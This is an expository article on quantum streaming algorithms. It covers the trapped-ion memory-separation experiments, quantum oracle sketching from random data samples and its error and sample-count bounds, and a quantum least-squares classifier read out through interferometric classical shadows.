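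This was the first exponential saving for a natural streaming problem, but its practical value is doubtful. The gain in accuracy is small, and no machine with so little memory, quantum or classical, can do better than 1/2. Ignoring constants, the quantum machine needs less memory only above roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ accounts. For a million accounts, the quantum figure, (log n)⁵, is about 3 million, while the classical figure, √n, is 1,000.

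In *How to Design a Quantum Streaming Algorithm Without Knowing Anything About Quantum Computing* (2024), the same three researchers showed that one tool, which they called the pair sketch, is enough for Hidden Matching, triangle counting and Max-DiCut. A pair sketch is a superposition over a set of items, and measuring it helps to determine whether two given items are both in the set. The three problems were the only ones for which anyone had shown that a quantum machine could save memory while reading the stream once.

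### Two experiments with trapped ions

In 2025, two groups tested such memory savings on Quantinuum computers, which use electrically charged atoms as qubits. Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, used one machine at two moments in place of Alice and Bob. They designed a new task in which the classical memory required to match n qubits grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. They decided against Hidden Matching because its requirement grows only as 2^(n/2), which makes the gap too small for current devices. Even a perfect device would need nine qubits before the proven classical minimum exceeded the number of qubits.

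In each trial, the computer received a description of a random 12-qubit state and prepared an approximation of it. It then received a randomly chosen measurement, carried it out and returned the 12-bit result. The score depended on how likely each result would have been on a perfect device. Random guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect device scores about 1.

The quantum computer averaged a score of 0.427 over 10,000 trials. Kretschmer and colleagues proved that a classical machine needs at least 78 bits of memory to match this average. To allow for statistical error, they repeated the calculation for a score five standard errors lower, which gave 62 bits. They also described a classical method that needs 330 bits for the measured score and 382 bits for a score five standard errors higher. Even a better classical algorithm would need at least 62 bits, about five times the number of qubits.

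The count covers only what the machine carries from the first moment to the second. It excludes the full description of the state, which lists 4,096 amplitudes and takes far more than 382 bits, because that description is part of the input. The experiment also left a loophole, because the random choice of measurement was already in the control hardware before the computer prepared the state, and the state could in principle have depended on it. Kretschmer and colleagues suggested choosing the measurement later in a future experiment. They also calculated that matching a nearly perfect 26-qubit device would take at least 1.1 million classical bits.

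Niroula, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Realization of a Quantum Streaming Algorithm on Long-lived Trapped-ion Qubits*, ran Hidden Matching as an actual stream. A separate server held the bits and pairs, and Quantinuum's Helios computer requested them over a network while its qubits kept their state. This is hard for some other kinds of hardware because a network request typically takes milliseconds, and many superconducting qubits lose their state in less than one.

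The tests used 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden bits, with up to 3,513 two-qubit gates in a run. Even without errors, a single run gives the right answer a quarter of the time, the wrong answer an eighth of the time and no answer otherwise. The machine therefore needs several copies of the state and a majority vote. As the problem grew, errors made right answers rarer, so the machine needed more copies.

None of the tests saved memory. For 32 hidden bits, the best known classical method needs only about 12 bits, while one copy of the quantum state already takes 7 qubits. Niroula and colleagues concluded that a real saving requires error correction. They estimated what that saving would take using seven copies of the state and an efficient error-correcting code, assuming that one physical operation in 10,000 fails.

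| Hidden bits | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Classical bits, best known method | Classical bits, proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 497 | 47,800 | 210,000 | 12,500 |
| 10¹¹ | 539 | 50,100 | 663,000 | 39,600 |
| 10¹² | 581 | 53,100 | 2,100,000 | 125,000 |

By these figures, the quantum machine would beat the best known classical method at 10¹⁰ hidden bits, but every possible classical method only at around 10¹². Niroula and colleagues compared classical bits with physical qubits, which is a stricter standard than counting logical qubits, as Zhao and colleagues do. At 10¹² hidden bits, the computation would also need more than a trillion Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that take substantial resources to protect from errors.

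### What changes when the data arrive in random order

The server in this experiment sent all the hidden bits before the first pair. The classical lower bound for Hidden Matching relies on this order, because a classical machine has to select which bits to keep before it receives the pairs that determine which ones matter. If the bits and pairs arrive in random order, the problem becomes easy. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) notes that, on average, fewer than two bits then arrive before the first pair. A classical machine can store that pair and wait for its two bits, which takes about 40 bits of memory when N is a million.

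The lower bounds for triangle counting and Max-DiCut have the same weakness because both use Hidden Matching with the data placed before the questions. For Max-DiCut, the quantum advantage disappears when the input arrives in random order, at least at the accuracy that Kallaugher and colleagues reached. Saxena, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming complexity of CSPs with randomly ordered constraints*, gave a classical algorithm for this setting that achieves a 0.483-approximation with O(log n) bits of memory.

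Their algorithm stores a few edges from the start of the stream, which are a fair sample of the whole graph if the stream is in random order. It then counts the incoming and outgoing edges at their endpoints as the rest of the stream goes by. These counts show how many edges run between accounts of different bias, the same information that the quantum machine extracts from its superposition. Only the first few edges need to be random, and an opponent could arrange all the others. If the algorithm can read the stream twice, no edges need to be random, because it can choose its sample on the first pass and count on the second.

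Classical algorithms have since improved further. *Near-optimal streaming approximation for Max-DICUT in sublinear space using two passes* (2025) lists a ratio of 0.485 for random order, slightly better than the quantum algorithm's 0.4844. For graphs in which no account has more than a fixed number of arrows, classical algorithms can get as close to a ratio of 1/2 as desired.

Even when the edges arrive in random order, a classical machine needs Ω(√n) bits to do better than halving the number of edges in Max-Cut, the version of the problem without directions. But Kallaugher and Parekh had already proved that quantum machines have no significant advantage for Max-Cut in the usual worst-case setting.

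Random order is usually the more realistic assumption for machine learning, because data such as film reviews doesn't arrive in an order chosen to make it hard to process with little memory. Zhao and colleagues cite this objection to earlier work, and their lower bound holds for randomly drawn samples. Random samples also create a problem for the quantum machine, because it can no longer flip each sign exactly once.

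## How random samples are turned into quantum queries

After a million random draws from a million film reviews, about 368,000 reviews never come up and about 264,000 come up more than once. The single flips that work for Hidden Matching would therefore leave many signs wrong.

Quantum oracle sketching replaces the flip with a much smaller turn, so the turns from many samples of the same review add up to one flip. In a long stream, all reviews appear about equally often, so the turns for each review add up to roughly the right total.

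### One small turn per sample

An arrow in a plane can represent a complex amplitude, with the arrow's angle as the phase. Turning the arrow half a circle, or π radians, reverses the amplitude's sign.

Suppose there are N items, numbered from 1 to N, and item x has the label f(x), which is 0 or 1. The machine fixes the number of samples, M, in advance. For every sample (x, f(x)), it applies the gate

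V = exp( i · (πN/M) · f(x) · |x⟩⟨x| )

and discards the sample. The factor |x⟩⟨x| confines the gate to the basis state x. If the label is 1, the amplitude of x turns by πN/M radians and all other amplitudes stay the same. If the label is 0, nothing happens. To single out one item, the gate has to involve every qubit that holds the item number, which means 20 qubits for a million items. Zhao and colleagues put the work per sample at about log N elementary operations.

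These gates only rotate amplitudes, so their order does not matter. If an item with label 1 is sampled h times, its amplitude rotates by h·πN/M radians. With evenly distributed samples, h is close to M/N, so the total rotation is close to π and the sign flips. Together, the M gates approximate the phase oracle.

In an example with N = 4 items and M = 400 samples, items 1 and 3 have the label 1. Each sample of item 1 or 3 turns that item's amplitude by 4π/400, or about 0.031 radians. Each item comes up 100 times on average, which would turn the amplitude of item 1 or 3 by π, or about 3.14 radians. In one run, the four items might come up 108, 95, 91 and 106 times. The amplitude of item 1 then turns by 3.39 radians and that of item 3 by 2.86, while the amplitudes of items 2 and 4 do not turn. Errors of this size are typical because the standard deviation of each count is about 8.7, which corresponds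 to 0.27 radians.

Stefano Markidis, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, points out in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) that a classical computer could first add up each item's turns. The quantum computer would apply a single gate per item, such as one turn of 3.39 radians for item 1. But the classical computer would have to store the totals, so the proven memory saving would no longer apply.

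### Why the average error is so small

A typical phase error of 0.27 radians has little effect on the results. Suppose the machine starts with items 1 and 2 in equal superposition, (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2. A perfect phase oracle gives (−|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2, and the interference measurement from Hidden Matching then shows with certainty that the two labels differ. If the phase of item 1 differs from π by δ radians, the measurement gives the wrong answer with probability sin²(δ/2), which is about δ²/4. For δ = 0.27, that is about 2%.

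The whole operation behaves in the same way. A perfect oracle multiplies the amplitude of item 1 by −1, and a run whose phase is off by δ multiplies it by −exp(iδ). Over many runs, overshoots and undershoots are about equally common, so to first order they cancel. The average factor therefore has the right phase, but its magnitude is too small by about half the mean square of δ. Here that is 0.27²/2, or about 0.04, so the average factor is about −0.96.

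Because the machine keeps no record of its samples, the probabilities of its final results depend only on the average effect of all the sample sequences it could have received. *Concentration for random product formulas* (2020), by Chen, Huang, Kueng and Tropp, had already shown for a related method that the average of many random gate sequences has a smaller error bound than a single sequence.

By the same calculation, when N is large, the number of times an item appears has a standard deviation of about √(M/N). Each appearance adds πN/M radians to the phase, so the phase has a standard deviation of about π√(N/M). The error of the average is about half the square of this, or π²N/(2M), so it falls in proportion to N/M. In the small example, using 40,000 samples instead of 400 reduces the typical phase error by a factor of ten, to 0.027 radians, and the error of the average by a factor of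 a hundred, to about 0.0004.

Zhao and colleagues proved that 2π²N/ε samples, or about 20N/ε, are always enough for an error of ε. They measure the error by the diamond distance, which compares the approximate query with a perfect one over all input states and all measurements. With an error of ε, the probability of any result changes by at most ε/2. An algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time with perfect queries therefore succeeds at least 98.5% of the time if the total error is 0.01. The approximation makes failure slightly more likely but does not make a successful estimate less precise.

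To get from the error of the average to a bound on probabilities, the proof of this theorem uses the mixing lemma. Richard Allen, Soonwon Choi and Angus Lowe alerted Zhao and colleagues to a mistake in earlier work on random gates. The preprint traces the mistake to the proof of this lemma in an earlier version of *Concentration for random product formulas*, which Huang had co-written. The current preprint contains a new proof of the lemma with an additional factor of 2, which is included in the theorem's constant. That factor allows for the scatter of individual runs around the average, which can contribute as much error as the average itself.

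A factor of 2 in the error at most doubles the number of samples. It does not change growth rates such as N/ε, so the theorems about memory are unaffected. One line in a later proof still has half the current constant, presumably left over from before the correction.

### Why random rotations usually fail

Earl Campbell's *A random compiler for fast Hamiltonian simulation* (2018) introduced qDRIFT, a method that uses random gates to simulate how a physical system changes over time. The system's energy is a sum of many terms. qDRIFT repeatedly picks one term at random and applies a short rotation for that term alone. Quantum oracle sketching does the same with one term per item, but its random picks come from the data stream. Most sequences of random gates produce far larger errors than sequences of this form.

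The standard analysis of qDRIFT would give an error of about N²/M for a phase query. Each gate turns by an angle of about πN/M. The random choice leaves an average error per gate of roughly the square of that angle, which adds up to M·(πN/M)² = π²N²/M over M gates. No better bound is possible for rotations in general.

With a million items and two billion samples, each turn is about 0.0016 radians. If every gate turned the same amplitude forwards or backwards at random, then after two billion steps the amplitude would typically be about 70 radians, or more than 11 full circles, from its starting angle. Its final angle would be essentially random, making interference impossible. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence.

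In quantum oracle sketching, gates for different items act on different basis states (orthogonal subspaces). Only about 2,000 of the two billion gates affect any given item, so its phase is typically off by √2,000 × 0.0016, or about 0.07 radians. Because the errors of different items stay separate, the overall error depends on the worst item rather than the sum over all million, which reduces it from N²/M to N/M.

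Zhao and colleagues give explicit sample counts for three ways of bounding the error. The counts below are for N = 10⁶ and an error of 0.01.

| What the proof uses | Growth in N and ε | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations in general, average over runs | N²/ε | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Separate basis states, nearly every single run accurate | N·log N/ε² | more than 10¹³ |
| Separate basis states, average over runs | N/ε | 2 × 10⁹ |

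A method that needed N² samples would be useless for saving memory, because a classical machine with hardly any memory could do as well with that many. The classical machine can look up the label of a particular review by waiting until that review comes up, which takes about N samples. No question about f requires more than N look-ups, so about N² samples are enough to answer any of them.

A classical machine with room for all the labels needs far fewer samples than the quantum machine. Seeing each of a million reviews at least once takes about 14 million random draws on average. Quantum oracle sketching uses less memory, but it needs two billion samples for a single query with an error of 0.01.

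### The cost of repeated queries

Most quantum algorithms make more than one query. The machine has discarded its earlier samples, so it builds each query from a fresh batch. The same review can appear in several batches, as long as the draws are independent. Markidis notes that reusing one approximate query would also correlate the errors, which would require a separate analysis.

The errors of separate queries add up at most linearly. For a total error of ε, each of Q queries may therefore have an error of ε/Q, which takes about N/(ε/Q) = NQ/ε samples. With Q such batches, the total is

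M = Q · Θ(NQ/ε) = Θ(NQ²/ε),

where Θ means that the quantity grows exactly at this rate, apart from constant factors. One factor of Q comes from the number of batches and the other from the greater accuracy that each batch needs. With a million items and a total error of 0.01, ten queries take about 200 billion samples.

The proof relies on the average over runs here too. If it required nearly every run to be accurate, the samples per query would grow as 1/ε² and the total as Q³. Many algorithms also use a query in reverse, or only when a control qubit is 1. Neither requires more samples, because the machine only has to turn the amplitudes in the opposite direction or add a control to each gate.

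### Why a general method cannot use fewer samples

Zhao and colleagues proved that the factor Q² is unavoidable for any method that can supply queries to every quantum algorithm and works for every data distribution up to a given maximum frequency. They showed that such a method could detect tiny differences in frequency, a task that statistically requires a minimum number of samples.

Suppose every item has the label 1, and a data stream is either even, with all N items equally frequent, or skewed. In the skewed stream, item 1 is more frequent than average by a fraction 1/(2Q), and item 2 is less frequent by the same fraction. Each query rotates an item's amplitude in proportion to the item's frequency, by π radians for an item of average frequency. After Q queries to the skewed stream, the amplitude of item 1 has rotated by πQ + π/2 radians and that of item 2 by πQ − π/2.

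The phases differ by π, so items 1 and 2 end up with opposite signs in an equal superposition, whereas the even stream gives them the same sign. With Q perfect queries, a single measurement can therefore tell the two streams apart with certainty.

Anyone who has only samples must detect the difference from how often each item comes up. Each item comes up about M/N times, with random variation of about √(M/N), and the difference is (M/N)/(2Q). The difference exceeds the variation only when M is more than about 4NQ². For a million items and Q = 100, the frequencies differ from the average by 0.5%, and detecting this takes about 40 billion samples. Quantum processing of the samples cannot avoid this limit, so no method can build 100 accurate queries from far fewer samples.

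To account for the error ε, the proof joins about 1/(3ε) blocks of Q queries into one long computation. The computation's total error is at most 1/3, which is small enough to tell the streams apart. It makes Q/(3ε) queries, so it needs on the order of N(Q/ε)² samples. Dividing by the number of blocks gives NQ²/ε samples per block, up to constants.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the quadratic growth in the number of samples to the Born rule, which says that probabilities are squared amplitudes. A small difference in phase builds up in the amplitudes in proportion to the number of queries. Samples reveal only probabilities, and detecting a difference Q times smaller takes Q² times as many samples. The theorem also rules out using refined versions of qDRIFT to improve on this scaling when an algorithm makes one query after another.

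The proof depends on the possibility that the frequencies are slightly uneven. If all items were guaranteed to be equally frequent, a machine with room to store N labels could collect the whole function from about 14 million samples and then make any number of exact queries. The limit also applies only to methods that work with every quantum algorithm, so a method designed for one task might need fewer samples.

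### Data that repeat themselves

The calculations so far assume independent samples, but in practice samples taken close together are often related. Most film reviews in one month might be about the new releases, and an astronomer's measurements vary with the weather. Zhao and colleagues model this with "situations" that last for a while and then change at random. Situations can be nested, such as the weather within a season. Samples far enough apart are independent, and the separation required is called the refreshing time.

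The repetition number R measures how redundant the data are. Suppose a block of samples as long as the refreshing time starts with a particular item. R is how many more copies of that item the block contains, on average, than a typical block does. The first sample counts, so R is about 1 for independent samples. If this number varies between items, R is the largest value.

In one of the preprint's examples, a coin toss selects one of two situations, which lasts for N samples. The items within a situation are random, and each sample also records which situation it belongs to. R is only about 1.5 in this example. In another, the stream repeats one random item N times before moving on to the next, and R is N − 1.

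The number of samples needed for one query grows in proportion to R. With the constants in the proof, it is about 75NR/ε, compared with 20N/ε for independent samples. The stream that repeats each item N times therefore requires on the order of N²/ε samples. No method could do much better on that stream, because seeing every item once takes at least N² samples.

Correlation between samples adds a new kind of error. If the machine has just processed samples from one situation, the next samples are likely to come from the same situation, so their frequencies differ from the long-run frequencies. The phases then have a bias as well as random scatter. Zhao and colleagues proved that this bias also falls as 1/M, and that the errors of successive queries still add up linearly. Their model requires every sample, considered on its own, to have the same distribution, so it covers conditions that come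 and go but not a permanent change in how often items appear.

### Unknown frequencies and the quantum singular value transformation

If some items are more frequent than others, a turn of πN/M per sample is wrong for some of them. An item that comes up 20% more often than average would turn by 1.2π in total instead of π. The machine could correct for this using each item's frequency, but storing N frequencies would take as much memory as storing the labels.

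Zhao and colleagues solve the problem with two standard tools. The first is the block encoding. Quantum gates preserve the length of a state, but most matrices do not, so a quantum computer cannot apply an arbitrary matrix A directly. A block encoding is a larger operation, using additional qubits, that contains A as one of its blocks. If the additional qubits start as 0 and a measurement finds them all 0 after the operation, the operation has applied A to the remaining qubits, up to a known scale factor.

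The second tool is the quantum singular value transformation (QSVT), which András Gilyén and colleagues published in 2019. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions. QSVT applies a block encoding and its inverse in turn, with rotations of an extra qubit in between. With suitable rotation angles, the circuit replaces each singular value σ with P(σ), where P is a polynomial whose degree is the number of times the circuit uses the block encoding. P must stay between −1 and 1 and contain only even or only odd powers. For a matrix with real eigenvalues, such as the one below, the same procedure works on the eigenvalues.

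To deal with unknown frequencies, the machine first uses smaller turns, so that the most frequent items turn by at most 1 radian. Items with label 0 do not turn, and items with label 1 turn by at least p_min/p_max radians, where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest frequencies. Combining this operation with its inverse gives a block encoding of a diagonal matrix whose entries are the sines of the angles. The last step maps entries of 0 to 1 and entries above a threshold to −1.

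The polynomial 1 − 2x² maps entries of 0 to 1 and entries of 1 to −1, but it maps 0.5 to 0.5. Polynomials of higher degree stay close to 1 near zero and then drop steeply to about −1. The required degree is about r·log(1/ε), where r is the ratio p_max/p_min. The circuit needs that many approximate queries, and as before, the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. For independent samples, the total is at most about r²N·log²(1/ε)/ε. If the most frequent item comes up ten times as often as the rarest, the number of samples therefore grows by a factor of up to 100. The method needs only two more qubits, but it requires a lower limit on how rare an item can be.

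Labels can also be longer than one bit, such as a rating from 0 to 255. As long as the machine uses every bit of each label it receives, longer labels require more gates but no additional samples.

### Matrices and vectors

Machine learning needs queries to tables of numbers as well as to yes-or-no labels. Each sample of a matrix A is a triple (i, j, A_ij), which gives the row, column and value of a randomly chosen nonzero entry. The number of samples needed depends on s, the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column assumes N = 10⁶, s = 10, R = 1 and an error of 0.01.

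| What the machine builds | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State with the entries of a vector as amplitudes | N/ε | 10⁸ |
| Query for the value of a matrix entry | RNs/ε | 10⁹ |
| Query for the position of a row's k-th nonzero entry | RNs³/ε | 10¹¹ |
| Block encoding of the matrix | RNs⁵/ε | 10¹³ |

A query for values works much like the phase oracle. Writing a number into a register of qubits means flipping some of the register's bits, and each sample of the entry performs a small fraction of those flips. The matrix has up to Ns nonzero entries, which take the place of the N items.

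An entry's position in its row is harder to find, because a sample gives the entry's column but not whether it is the second or the fifth nonzero entry in the row. The machine therefore keeps a count in the phase. Each sample (i, j) rotates the phase of the amplitudes in row i for every column l to the right of column j. The phase for column l thus grows with the number of nonzero entries to its left. After a fixed shift that depends on k, the phase is negative if there are fewer than k such entries and positive otherwise. QSVT converts this sign into a bit.

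The machine then finds the column by binary search. Suppose a row has 16 columns, numbered 0 to 15, with nonzero entries in columns 3, 9 and 14, and the query is for the second entry. Only one entry lies to the left of column 8, so the answer is 8 or higher. Two lie to the left of column 12, so the answer is below 12. Two also lie to the left of column 10, so it is below 10. Only one lies to the left of column 9, so the answer is 9. Four steps are enough for 16 columns, and 20 are enough for a million. A second search then erases k, because leftover information would spoil the interference.

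The higher powers of s come from the same squaring as before. Phases for neighbouring counts differ by only about π/(2s) radians, so the polynomial that detects the sign needs a degree of about s. This multiplies the sample count by s², from Ns to Ns³. A standard construction then combines the queries into a block encoding of A/s. Enlarging this to A/2 takes about s repetitions, which multiplies the sample count by s² again.

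For a matrix with 100 nonzero entries in some row or column, s⁵ is 10 billion. The theorems require s to grow no faster than a power of log N, so the factor does not change the overall result, but it could be decisive for real data. The fifth power is an upper bound, and the proof of optimality does not cover it. The number of qubits in all of these constructions grows only as a power of log N, so memory is not a problem.

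Zhao and colleagues use the name quantum state sketching for their method of turning a vector into a quantum state from samples (j, b_j) of single entries. The method first records the entries as phases through small turns. Combining this operation with its inverse gives the sines of the phases, and QSVT with a polynomial that approximates the arcsine then recovers the entries as amplitudes. Like the division in the 2008 linear-systems algorithm, this works only with a certain probability, which amplitude amplification can raise.

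If one of a million entries accounted for almost the whole length of the vector, a method that started from an equal superposition would succeed with a probability of only about one in a million. The method therefore includes a randomized Hadamard transform, which flips signs at random and then mixes the entries so that none dominates. A pseudorandom function supplies the signs, so the machine does not have to store them. After the mixing, a single sample affects many basis states, so the argument about separate subspaces no longer applies and the error bound requires a much longer proof.

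### Numerical checks

Zhao and colleagues compared these growth rates with computed errors for four kinds of operation: phase oracles, vector states, matrix values and matrix positions. For the phase oracle, they generated 100 random functions at each of 12 sizes between 100 and 1,000 items and used between 10⁵ and 10⁸ samples. For 1,000 items, the formula π²N/(2M) predicts an error of about 0.05 with 10⁵ samples and about 0.00005 with 10⁸. The matrices for the value queries had 100 rows and 250 to 2,000 nonzero entries, and those for the position queries had up to 500 rows with eight nonzero entries each.

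For all four, the fitted curves had a root-mean-square relative error below 3%. Zhao announced on Quantum Frontiers that the code is freely available.

The calculations mostly used the average operation instead of individual random runs. A simulated run has a known sequence of samples, so its error falls only as 1/√M. Matching the average operation's accuracy would require squaring the number of samples. The average operation gives an upper limit, up to constants, on the error that would affect measurements. The close fit therefore confirms the theory and suggests that the constants are moderate, but it does not show how a quantum device would perform.

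The tests also simplified the harder constructions by leaving out amplitude amplification for vectors and, for matrix positions, assuming that each sample contained a whole row, as it does in classification and dimension reduction. Every row had exactly eight nonzero entries, so the fits do not show how the resources needed for a position query grow with s.

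## How the quantum machine classifies data and finds principal components

Once a machine can build queries from samples, it can run quantum algorithms designed for QRAM. For all three tasks, Zhao and colleagues have the machine sketch queries to the data, prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution, and estimate one number from that state.

### Linear equations and heat loss in a power grid

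Suppose a power line connects two stations, and each station also supplies local users. A generator feeds 3 units of current into the first station. If the line and both groups of users have a conductance of 1, the voltages x₁ and x₂ satisfy

2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and −x₁ + 2x₂ = 0,

so x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The heat lost in the line is its conductance times the square of the voltage difference, which is (2 − 1)² = 1.

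A grid with N stations gives N such equations, Ax = b. Each sample contains one randomly chosen nonzero entry of A, with its row and column, and one randomly chosen entry of b. The user picks a symmetric matrix M, and the machine has to estimate

xᵀMx / (‖M‖ · ‖x‖²)

to within an error ε. The expression xᵀMx is a quadratic form, a sum of products of two entries of x, and ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector. For the heat loss in the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so ‖M‖ = 2. Since ‖x‖² = 5, the answer is 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1. A quantum state always has length 1, so the user learns the loss relative to the overall size of the voltages but not the loss in watts.

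The theorem requires that A be sparse and well conditioned, and that a small quantum circuit can measure M. In the example, the state has amplitudes 0.894 and 0.447. The interference measurement from Hidden Matching gives the "opposite signs" outcome with probability exactly 0.1, which is the number the user wants.

To prepare the state, the machine uses a solver that Pedro Costa and colleagues published in 2022. It needs about κ queries, where κ is the condition number. Estimating a probability of 0.1 to within an error ε of 0.01 would take about 900 runs by simple repetition. Amplitude estimation, which makes many uses of the circuit interfere before the measurement, needs on the order of 1/ε uses, or about 100. The total is roughly κ/ε queries. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries, so it is about N·s⁵κ²/ε², ignoring logarithms, where s is the largest number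 of nonzero entries in any row or column.

### The least-squares support vector machine

For classification, each sample is a complete row of the data: the number i of a review, its list of features xᵢ and its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The rows form a matrix X with N rows and D columns. The machine uses a least-squares support vector machine, also known as a ridge classifier. It assigns a weight to every feature and chooses the weight vector w that minimizes

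‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalizes predictions that differ from the labels. The second, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and the user sets its strength, λ. The best weights have an explicit formula, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so training means solving a linear system. The classifier labels a new review x′ positive if x′·w is greater than zero and negative if it is less.

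Here is a dataset of four reviews and four words:

| Review | superb | gripping | dull | slow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With λ = 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.2. A new review that calls a film superb but slow scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it is positive. One that calls a film gripping but dull scores −0.4.

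The margin of a new review is |x′·w|/‖w‖, its distance from the boundary between the two classes. Both of these reviews have a margin of 0.45. The theorem covers only reviews with a margin of at least 1/poly(log N, log D), which Zhao and colleagues call classifiable. The new review must also be sparse, with no entry larger than 1.

The training data must meet three conditions. X must be sparse in both directions, so each review contains few words and each word occurs in few reviews. The regularized condition number,

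κ = √((σ²max + λ)/(σ²min + λ)),

must be small, where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values of X. Finally, the best weights must achieve a loss at most 99% as large as setting every weight to zero would. In the example κ is 1.6, and the loss is 30% of that value.

### From the reviews to a state of weights

To classify "superb but slow", the machine first needs queries to X and y. The labels are all +1 or −1, so one sketched phase oracle is enough to prepare their state, which in the example is ½(|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩ − |4⟩). The matrix needs a block encoding, which accounts for nearly all of the samples. To build it, the machine picks one position at random from each row it receives and does not use the label. Markidis stresses that a sample count for one kind of query does not apply to another.

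The machine then adds D extra rows below X, one for each word, and D zeros below y. Each extra row has a single nonzero entry, √λ, which penalizes a nonzero weight for that word. Solving this larger system by ordinary least squares gives exactly the regularized weights. The extra rows are the same for every dataset, so the machine needs no samples to build them.

Next, QSVT inverts the singular values of the larger matrix. Its polynomial must stay between −1 and 1, so it approximates 1/(2κσ) instead of 1/σ, and its degree grows roughly as κ. The factor of 1/(2κ) makes the operation likely to fail, but the 99% condition guarantees that the successful part of the state has an amplitude of at least about 1/(20κ). This amplitude could be far smaller if the labels had almost nothing to do with the words. Amplitude amplification raises the amplitude to nearly 1 in about κ rounds of about κ queries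 each, so preparing the state takes about κ² queries.

The result is the state |w⟩, whose amplitudes are the weights divided by the length of the weight vector. In the example they are 0.67, 0.22, −0.67 and −0.22. Two qubits hold the four weights, and 20 qubits would hold a million.

### Keeping the sign

The label of the new review depends on the overlap ⟨x′|w⟩, the inner product of |w⟩ with a state |x′⟩ that represents the review. The overlap is 0.32 for "superb but slow" and −0.32 for "gripping but dull". A direct test of whether |w⟩ matches |x′⟩ gives a yes with probability |⟨x′|w⟩|², which is 0.1 for both reviews, so this test cannot tell a positive review from a negative one.

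The Hadamard test solves this problem with one extra qubit. The machine prepares

(|0⟩|x′⟩ + |1⟩|w⟩)/√2

and makes the two halves interfere. The extra qubit then gives 0 with probability (1 + ⟨x′|w⟩)/2. This is 66% for "superb but slow" and 34% for "gripping but dull", so about 50 runs are enough to determine the sign with 99% confidence.

The number of runs grows as the inverse square of the overlap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a margin of 10⁻⁴ would take on the order of 10⁸ runs. Every run needs a new copy of |w⟩, which the machine has to build from new samples.

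The Hadamard test also requires the machine to have the new review before it processes the data, because the review is part of the state. To label a second review, the machine would have to repeat the whole procedure.

### A classical model for many reviews

In *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (2020), Huang, Kueng and Preskill showed how to make a classical shadow, a short record of random measurements on copies of a quantum state. A classical computer can use this record to estimate many properties of the state, and researchers can choose those properties after taking the measurements.

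The quantum computer applies a random Clifford circuit to each copy and measures all the qubits. Clifford circuits use a restricted set of gates, and classical computers can simulate these circuits efficiently. The circuit and the measurement result identify a stabilizer state, which is a state that a Clifford circuit can produce from qubits that all start as 0. *Predicting Features of Quantum Systems from Very Few Measurements* (2019) points out that these states take little storage. About n² bits are enough for n qubits.

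An ordinary shadow of |w⟩ would lose the sign, just as the direct test does. Zhao and colleagues therefore take a shadow of a different state,

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|w⟩)/√2,

and call the method an interferometric classical shadow. The first half of this state is a fixed reference that does not depend on any new review. It preserves the sign of |w⟩, because changing the sign of |w⟩ would change the state's second half relative to its first.

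To label a review x′ later, the classical computer considers two states,

|x′₊⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|x′⟩)/√2 and |x′₋⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ − |1⟩|x′⟩)/√2.

If the overlap ⟨x′|w⟩ is c, the shadowed state would pass a test for |x′₊⟩ with probability ((1 + c)/2)² and a test for |x′₋⟩ with probability ((1 − c)/2)². The first probability minus the second is c. For "superb but slow", this is 0.433 − 0.117 = 0.316.

The computer estimates this difference from the stored record. Each stored stabilizer state φ gives one rough estimate,

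(2D + 1) · (|⟨x′₊|φ⟩|² − |⟨x′₋|φ⟩|²),

when D is a power of 2. Because x′ has only a few nonzero entries, this takes few steps. A single estimate may be off by more than the overlap itself, but the errors average out. The computer divides the estimates into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so that a few extreme values do little harm.

About log(m)/ε² copies are enough to estimate m overlaps to within ε, so labelling a million reviews takes about 20 times as many copies as labelling a few. Zhao and colleagues proved that about s·log(D)/ε² copies, up to a logarithm of 1/ε, are enough for every possible review with at most s words. The quantum computer is then no longer needed, because the record is an ordinary classical file that can be used to label any number of sparse, classifiable reviews.

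Other kinds of shadow use simpler measurements on one qubit at a time. But *Classical Shadows with Selective GHZ Measurements* (2026) notes that this approach takes many measurements to estimate properties that involve many qubits at once, and the overlap with a review involves all of them. The Clifford version handles such properties well but needs deeper circuits, which are a serious difficulty on current devices. The extra depth matters little in this algorithm, because a Clifford circuit on 21 qubits takes on the order of hundreds of gates, while sketching a single query takes billions.

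Whether the model saves memory depends on the size of the problem. The theorem's bound on its memory is about s²(log D)³/γ², where γ is the smallest margin the model has to handle. With s = 10, γ = 0.1 and every constant set to 1, that is 80 million bits for a million words, while storing a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million. For 10¹² words, the shadow would take 640 million bits and the list of weights 32 trillion. The real-data tests with fewer than 60 logical qubits did not use a shadow. Their qubit count is for a machine that labels a single review with the Hadamard test.

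### Why this respects Holevo's bound

With a million words, each measurement in the shadow acts on 21 qubits and gives 21 bits, as Holevo's bound allows. The model uses many such measurements, each on a new copy of the state, but the full record is still far too small to hold all the weights once D is large enough.

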